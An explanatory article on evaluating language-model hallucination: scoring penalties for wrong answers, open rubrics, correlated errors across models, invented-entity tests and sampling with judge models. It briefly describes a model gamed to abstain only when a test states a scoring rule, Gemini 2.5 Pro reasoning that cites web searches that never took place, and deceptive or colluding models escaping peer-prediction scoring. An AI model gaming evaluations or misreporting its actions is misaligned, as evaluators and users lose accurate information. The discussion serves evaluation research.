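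GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score because it guessed so often. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, putting it ahead of one that refused everything.

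### The results in December 2026

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting.

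The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 had the top three net scores, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy must have been below about 66%. With higher accuracy and so few errors, it would have placed in the top three. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%. Its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small can't store many obscure facts, so it probably achieved this rate by abstaining often.

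Accuracy measures how often a model gives the right answer, while the hallucination rate measures how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions on this benchmark correctly and gave false answers to 12%, which is more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon failed on more questions but almost never gave a false answer to them.

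The hallucination rate matters more as subjects become more obscure. Suppose that two models each know the populations of 10% of 1,000 little-known towns, and that their hallucination rates are the same as on AA-Omniscience:

| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Share of attempted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 100 | 513 | 387 | 16% |
| 4% | 100 | 36 | 864 | 74% |

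A user could reasonably rely on the second model's answers as a first guide, but not on the first model's. Neither company has shown that its model's rate would stay the same on such towns, so an evaluator would have to measure the rate there.

Comparing hallucination rates between models is also not entirely fair, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, these are the hardest 21% of the benchmark, where faulty references could also account for a larger share of the apparent errors. If 3% of the references were wrong and the model had answered all of those questions correctly, its real hallucination rate would be 9/18, or 50%.

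The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 31% of the questions wrong at launch, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the current ones wrong, but the newer model has a higher hallucination rate because it leaves fewer questions unanswered. The comparison isn't exact because the questions have changed, but the rate could rise in the same way on a fixed set.

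This affects the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. It leaves out the net score and instead gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, then learns the answer to one of the nine on which it abstained:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
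| Before | 79 | 12 | 9 | 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 |
| After | 80 | 12 | 8 | 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 |

The model has learned a fact and made no new mistakes, but its contribution to the index falls slightly. A net score would rise from 67 to 68. Evaluators can avoid such problems by publishing how many answers were right, wrong or abstentions, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

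### Rankings depend on the cost of an error

A small test of long-tail knowledge shows how the penalty for a wrong answer can change which model ranks first. The test appears in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Team members wrote more than 100 questions about niche subjects they knew well, such as how many Premier League goals Jihai Sun scored. They kept 39 clear, well-sourced questions that at least one model had failed to answer correctly, and asked each model every question four times.

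At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 answered 82.7% correctly and 14.1% wrongly, while the smaller GPT-5-mini answered 60.3% correctly and 7.1% wrongly. The two models score the same when

82.7 − 14.1p = 60.3 − 7.1p

which gives p = 22.4 / 7.0 = 3.2.

| Cost of a wrong answer | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 82.7 | 60.3 | GPT-5 |
| 1 (net score) | 68.6 | 53.2 | GPT-5 |
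| 3.2 | 37.6 | 37.6 | Equal |
| 5 | 12.2 | 24.8 | GPT-5-mini |
| 9 | −44.2 | −3.6 | GPT-5-mini |

GPT-5-mini is the better choice when a false answer would do more than 3.2 times as much harm as a right answer would do good. If it would do nine times as much harm, refusing every question would score higher than either model.

The crossover value of 3.2 is very uncertain because the test had only 39 questions. GPT-5-mini gave about three wrong answers per run and GPT-5 gave five or six. One more or one fewer wrong answer per run from either model would move the crossover to somewhere between about 2.3 and 5.1. The questions were also fairly easy for a long-tail test, as the team notes.

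GPT-5-mini's caution disappeared when it reasoned for longer:

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 64.1% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| High | 64.7% | 26.3% | 9.0% |

From low to high reasoning effort, its share of right answers rose by 4.4 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 19.2. Fewer than one in five of the additional answers was right, so the extra reasoning would lower a net score. At high effort, GPT-5 had more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5-mini, so it would rank higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, abstained more often with reasoning (14.7% of the questions) than without it (7.7%).

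On SimpleQA, a very small cost is enough to change the order of two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. Almost any user would set a larger penalty than that for a false answer.

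### Does accuracy scoring encourage models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues use this pair of models to argue that accuracy scoring is one reason models still hallucinate. They set out the argument in 2025 and developed it in a 2026 *Nature* paper. In their view, developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing, so they don't train models to abstain often enough on rarely documented facts.

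If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however uncertain the model is. A model that picks a whole number between 3,000 and 5,000 for the town's population has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right, so its expected score is still higher than if it had abstained.

As a second step, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. A developer using these tests to choose between two otherwise identical models would therefore prefer the one that always guessed.

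The mathematics is sound, and the survey supports the claim that major benchmarks rewarded guessing in 2025. It is less certain how much of models' guessing is due to the benchmarks, because the 2025 paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Human raters could also encourage guessing, since they penalise refusals heavily and often fail to notice false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are scored. They don't think that adding more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because developers would still care most about the many tests that reward guessing. Under their proposal, each question would state its scoring rule. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 9, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 90%. The *Nature* paper calls this an open rubric. With a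 closed rubric, the model isn't told how its errors will be scored.

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues' main additions to this practice are stating the penalty in the question and using it in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, in which models fix software bugs.

A stated penalty also makes comparisons fairer. With a hidden one, a cautious model and a bold one may each be best for different users, and the evaluator's choice of penalty decides which one wins. If the model knows the penalty, it can adapt. In the invented example of 1,000 town questions, the best policy changes with the cost of an error:

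| Stated cost of an error | Best policy | Total points | Points if the model answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer everything | 380 | 380 |
| 1 | Answer if more than 50% sure | 240 | −240 |
| 9 | Answer if more than 90% sure | 100 | −5,200 |

An evaluator can therefore ask the same questions several times with different penalties for wrong answers and check whether the model adjusts. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It is easier to test than stated confidence, because the evaluator only has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each penalty.

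OpenAI's published code for the *Nature* paper includes a test of how models respond to such instructions. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the test gives four leading models every SimpleQA question under different instructions about abstaining, then grades the replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt. This kind of experiment can show whether existing models change their behaviour when told the stakes, but finding out whether developers would produce more truthful models if the main benchmarks adopted open rubrics would involve training new ones.

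### Objections to open rubrics

A model can follow a stated confidence threshold only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. If it is 95% confident in a false population figure, a 90% threshold will not stop it from answering. The *FlagEval Findings Report* suggests that an open rubric could help some models more than others. The report used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the certainty of each model's reasoning with that of its final answer on the long-tail questions. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the levels of certainty differed in 69.9% of cases. Many of its reasoning texts expressed doubts that its answers left out, and a penalty for wrong answers might lead it to decline to answer in such cases.

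Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers almost always matched its reasoning in certainty, but often because both were overconfident. It got 18.6% of the questions wrong and never abstained. In about 40% of cases, its reasoning referred to a web search that had not taken place. The team saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the model may have had doubts that the summaries omitted. If it didn't, a penalty for wrong answers would help little on its own.

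The choice of penalty is also partly arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues say it should ideally reflect the harm an error would cause, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user. A wrong population figure might not matter to a casual reader but might force a historian to publish a correction. Stating the penalty tells the model and the reader how answers are scored, but it doesn't make the penalty right for either user.

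Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A developer could train a model to abstain when the prompt includes a scoring rule and to guess otherwise. The model would then do well on an open-rubric test without being more reliable in ordinary use. An evaluator could check for this by also asking the questions without the rule and counting the false answers.

Right, wrong and "I don't know" are also too few categories, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If the true population is 3,862, an answer of 3,870 is usually less harmful than one of 38,620, but both receive the same penalty. The scoring rule also has to set how much credit a vaguer answer gets, as GRANOLA does.

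Penalties work only if the grader recognises wrong answers, which is a serious problem on obscure subjects without an answer key. Suppose a judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and gives each of them a full point. An answer that the model has simply invented then has an expected score of

f − (1 − f)·p

A model gains by inventing an answer when f, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, is above p/(1 + p), where p is the penalty for an error. The same threshold applies to the model's own confidence. In the solar-cell test, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when it had no key. With a penalty of 1, an invented answer would score an average of 0.16 points from that judge, so a model would do better to invent one than to admit that it didn't know. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of wrong answers, which would make the average −0.78. But it accepted 46.6% of the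 wrong answers from the best system, and at that rate an invented answer would lose only 0.07 points on average.

A higher penalty would restore the incentive to abstain, but a judge without a key also rejects some right answers. Claude rejected 30.7% of them. With a penalty of 9 per error, a model that knew the town's population for certain would have an expected score of 0.693 − 0.307 × 9, or about −2.1, so it would do better to abstain. Heavy penalties therefore require reliable references for the questions being scored.

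## How can an accuracy rate be estimated when few answers can be checked?

An archive might have a model's answers about 2,000 obscure towns but only enough time to look up 100 of them. To estimate how many are right, its staff could compare them with other models' answers, ask the model about towns that don't exist, or check a random 100 against printed volumes. The first two methods take less work, but only the random sample gives an accuracy rate without assumptions about how models make mistakes.

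### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose two models answer the same questions and give the same answer to 36% of them. If the models are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer, they agree only when both are right. If each has accuracy a, both are right with probability a², so a is √0.36, or 60%.

If 11 of those 36 percentage points come from shared wrong answers, both models are right on only 25% of the questions, so a is 50%. The evaluator sees 36% agreement in both cases.

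More generally, if c is the chance that two wrong answers match,

agreement = a² + c(1 − a)²

Even an evaluator who knew c might not be able to determine the accuracy. If c is 42%, which is realistic for some multiple-choice tests, 36% agreement is consistent with an accuracy of either 51% or 8%. The evaluator could rule out 8% on famous subjects, but it is quite plausible on obscure ones.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a guess at each right answer, such as the majority view, and uses the guesses to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends the method to language models. Platanios and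 colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often classifiers agree, and their *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) adds logical constraints, for example that nothing can be both a town and a river.

These methods typically assume that one model's mistake on a question makes another's no more likely, an assumption that fails when models share errors, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out. A case with three models shows what can go wrong. They label the same claims true or false, and each is right 80% of the time. If A is the share of claims on which two models agree, let m = 2A − 1 for that pair. If their mistakes are independent and each model does better than chance,

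accuracy of model 1 = ½ + ½√(m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃)

| | Models 1 and 2 agree | Either agrees with model 3 | Estimated accuracy of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 68% | 68% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Models 1 and 2 share some mistakes | 78% | 68% | 87%, 87%, 74% |

The two models that share mistakes appear more accurate than they are, and the independent one appears less accurate than it is. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives the same pattern in general. The evaluator cannot work out how much the errors overlap from the agreement rates, because the correlation between errors is a separate unknown, as *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) explains.

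### How often do models make the same mistake?

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time.

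*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more overlap in models' errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

These figures are probably too high for open questions such as a town's population, but models can give the same wrong answer to those too. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that when several models got a problem from the mathematics set MATH wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. None of these studies measured how often two models invent the same population, which is the figure the archive would need.

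An evaluator can't safely take c from one question format and use it for another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended questions, all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as would be expected from the correlations between pairs. When the same science questions were multiple choice, at least one model was nearly always right.

Shared knowledge does not explain all of the overlap. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the agreement between some pairs of models reached a κ of 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

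Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues write the share of false claims that two models both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, they would both accept 0.5% if their errors were independent, but 2.9% with a correlation of 0.36. In tests of 15 open-weight models, using classifiers trained on the models' activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

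Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead select models by how they write. They compress two models' answers to unrelated prompts together and treat the models as similar if the answers compress well. Majority votes by groups of five dissimilar models gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups. This is a useful gain, but most of the shared errors remained.

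Consensus does better on some reasoning problems. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models was the best way to pick a right answer from 12 candidates on every benchmark with room for improvement. A formula predicted the consensus's accuracy with an average error of 2.8 percentage points over seven benchmarks, but it relies on measurements, such as the correlation between errors, that an evaluator without an answer key doesn't have.

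### Proving that some errors are shared

Contradictions can reveal some of the errors that two models share, even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "The town had more than 4,000 inhabitants" and "The town had 4,000 or fewer inhabitants". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

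Suppose the models assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The evaluator can see these six contradictions and conclude that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so its verdicts are consistent and look the same as correct ones.

In the researchers' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The method gives a minimum for shared errors, not an accuracy rate. This minimum is least informative for consistent models, which rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

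### Does peer prediction solve the problem?

Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, called the expert, to estimate the probability of another model's answer before and after seeing the answer being scored. The score is

ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

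If an answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, it scores ln 4, or about 1.39. An answer that doesn't change the estimate scores 0. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often predict where others will go wrong, so informed answers are better predictors than uninformed ones.

Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect a higher score by being the only one to lie. The proof assumes that all the models share beliefs about how answers relate to one another. If there are enough models, a second version of the result holds approximately even when their beliefs differ. Neither version covers models that collude.

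Tests of the method covered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, drawn from datasets such as MATH and the exam-question collection MMLU. Larger Llama models scored higher on average than smaller ones. The scores also separated honest from deliberately deceptive answers when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models it assessed.

These questions mostly concern school and university subjects, not obscure facts, and the scores rank models without measuring how often each is right. Shared errors are also a problem. If most models gave the parish's population as the town's, a model that repeated the mistake would help to predict their answers, while one that gave the correct figure, 3,862, might not.

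The Surprisingly Popular algorithm, a related method, asks respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will vote, then chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. It can work when a knowledgeable minority expects the majority to be wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested it and four other voting rules with five open models, including on yes-or-no factual questions, and none of the rules consistently beat a single answer. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the algorithm's answer was right 80% of the time.

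### Asking about things that don't exist

An evaluator can do without an answer key by asking about something invented. If a town never existed, any population the model gives for it is wrong. *HalluLens* has two tests of this kind. One mixes up the words in real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 new names, and checks them against large databases of real ones. The other uses 1,950 names that language models made up for businesses, events and products, and searches the web for each name before using it.

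*HalluLens* calls the share of invented subjects that a model treats as real its "false acceptance rate", which differs from a judge's acceptance of wrong answers. The test also includes questions about real subjects, based on Wikipedia. The next table compares the two, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Invented subjects treated as real (average of both tests) | Real questions: right | Real questions: wrong | Real questions: declined |
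|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 32% | 12% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 9% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30% | 18% | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 17% | 75% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 8B did well on invented subjects largely because it declined to answer most questions, including 83% of those about real subjects. Qwen treated invented subjects as real less often than GPT-4o did, but gave far more wrong answers about real subjects. These are all older models, but the comparison shows that a model's error rate on invented subjects can't replace its error rate on real ones.

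The result also depends heavily on the kind of name. GPT-4o treated 66% of the invented species and medicines as real, but 19% of the invented businesses, events and products.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger set of 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then tested 23 models. The wording of the question greatly affected the results. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6% of a sample of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 42% of them when asked what they meant.

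Other recent tests also make up their subjects. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) builds new city names from the letter patterns of real ones, then removes any that appear in the place-name database GeoNames or in a web search. It invents names because nobody can establish whether a real but obscure one was in a model's training data. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) invents experts, such as a professor at a fictitious Zurich institute, but its designers did not measure how hard these inventions were to spot.

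Checks that a name is invented can be wrong, since a real hamlet may be missing from both a database and the web. A further check of part of *PhantomBench* using web searches suggested that 4.6% of the supposedly invented names existed, although removing them did not change the findings. Counting refusals as safe can also miss errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that declined to answer and found false information about related subjects in 17% of them.

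### Why isn't that the error rate on real obscure subjects?

A question about an invented town has no right answer, so it tests only whether the model declines. The error rate on real towns also depends on how often the model is right when it does answer:

share wrong = share answered × share of those answers that are wrong

If a model answers 40% of questions about obscure towns and half of those answers are right, it is wrong on 20% of all questions. If only a tenth are right, it is wrong on 36%.

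Invented subjects may not even give a good estimate of how often a model declines to answer. Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented names with abstention on real names that appeared at most 15 times in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, type of name and question, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common names. They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones in studies of model behaviour. But two rates can be strongly correlated and still differ in size. In the earlier comparison of made-up works with real but little-known ones, models declined more often on the made-up works. An evaluator who used those to estimate errors on the real works would have underestimated them.

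Invented subjects are still useful for finding models that rarely decline to answer when they lack information. A model that gives a population for 90 of 100 invented towns will probably also give one for most real towns it has no information about.

### Combining a small sample with a judge

The archive can estimate its model's accuracy by checking a random 100 of the 2,000 answers. If 48 are right, the estimate is 48%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

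A judge model can label all 2,000 answers cheaply, but its labels may be badly biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the checked answers to correct that bias. Let f be 1 if the judge accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N answers in total and n checked,

estimated accuracy = (sum of f over all N answers) / N + (sum of y − f over the n checked answers) / n

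The first part is the share of answers the judge accepts, and the second is the average correction. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the 2,000 answers, and the 100 checked ones turn out like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| Wrong | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The judge wrongly accepted 26 answers and wrongly rejected two, so the average correction is (2 − 26)/100, or −24 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 70% − 24 points = 46%. This is slightly below the 48% from the sample alone because the judge accepted 72% of the sample but only 70% of the whole set, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly more accurate than the set as a whole.

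The margin of error is about

1.96 × √(variance of f / N + variance of (y − f) / n)

Here the variances are 0.21 and 0.222, which gives about 9 percentage points. Labelling all 2,000 answers has therefore narrowed the margin by less than one point, because the judge accepts half of the wrong answers. A more accurate judge would help much more:

| Method, with 100 checked answers | Estimate | Margin of error | Hand checks needed for the same margin without a judge |
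|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 48% | 10 points | 100 |
| The judge above | 46% | 9 points | 107 |
| The judge above, with its labels given a weight of 0.54 | 47% | 8 points | 133 |
| A judge that mislabels 5% of answers | | 5 points | 400 |

The third row uses a later version of the method, PPI++, which multiplies the judge's labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. The data determine the weight, which is lower for a less informative judge. Without the weight, a bad judge can make the estimate worse. For example, a judge that accepted half the answers at random would widen the margin to about 14 points.

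The correction is valid whatever the judge's biases, as long as the checked answers are a random sample of the full set and the checks are right. Checking only answers about famous towns would make the correction too small, because judges accept more wrong answers about subjects they don't know. Checking only the answers that the judge rejected would miss all 26 wrong answers that it accepted.

### Sampling each popularity tier

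A random sample may contain too few well-known subjects to compare them with obscure ones. The evaluator can instead draw a separate random sample from each tier, then weight the results by the tiers' shares of the full set, or of users' questions. If w is a tier's share, p its accuracy and n the number of checks in it,

margin of error for the overall rate = 1.96 × √(sum of w²·p(1 − p)/n)

With 300 checks and invented accuracy figures, the evaluator could divide the work equally or in proportion to each tier's size:

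| Tier | Share of answers | Accuracy | Margin with equal samples (100 each) | Margin with proportional samples (30, 90 and 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10% | 95% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Torso | 30% | 75% | 8 points | 9 points |
| Tail | 60% | 40% | 10 points | 7 points |
| Overall | 100% | 56% | 6 points | 5 points |

Proportional samples give a better estimate of the overall accuracy rate and, in this case, of accuracy in the tail. Equal samples are better if the tail is a small part of the set but the evaluator particularly wants to know the model's accuracy there.

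A judge's labels need a separate correction in each tier. If the judge overestimates accuracy by 2 points on famous subjects and by 40 on obscure ones, a single correction for all tiers would make the model look less accurate on famous subjects, and more accurate on obscure ones, than it is.

The margin formula is also unreliable when nearly all the checked answers are wrong, which can easily happen on obscure topics. If none of 100 answers is right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true accuracy could be about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no right answers about 5% of the time.

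### When a careful checker can't settle an answer

Some answers will remain unsettled even after a visit to the archive, for instance because the relevant page is missing or two official volumes disagree. The evaluator can count these answers all as wrong and then all as right to get a range for the accuracy rate, as with claims that a search can't settle.

Suppose 12 of the 100 checked answers in the judge example cannot be settled, 40 are right, and 48 are wrong. The judge still accepts 72 of the 100 and 70% of the full set.

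| Treatment of the 12 unresolved answers | Right answers in the sample | Average correction | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 40 | 40% − 72% = −32 points | 38% |
| All right | 52 | 52% − 72% = −20 points | 50% |

The accuracy estimate is therefore between 38% and 50%. With a sampling margin of up to 10 points on each side, the archive could report a range of about 28% to 60%.

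Checking more towns would narrow the sampling margin but not the 12-point gap, unless the additional towns had better records. The gap is probably wider in the tail, where fewer records survive to check answers against, so the evaluator should report a separate range for each tier.
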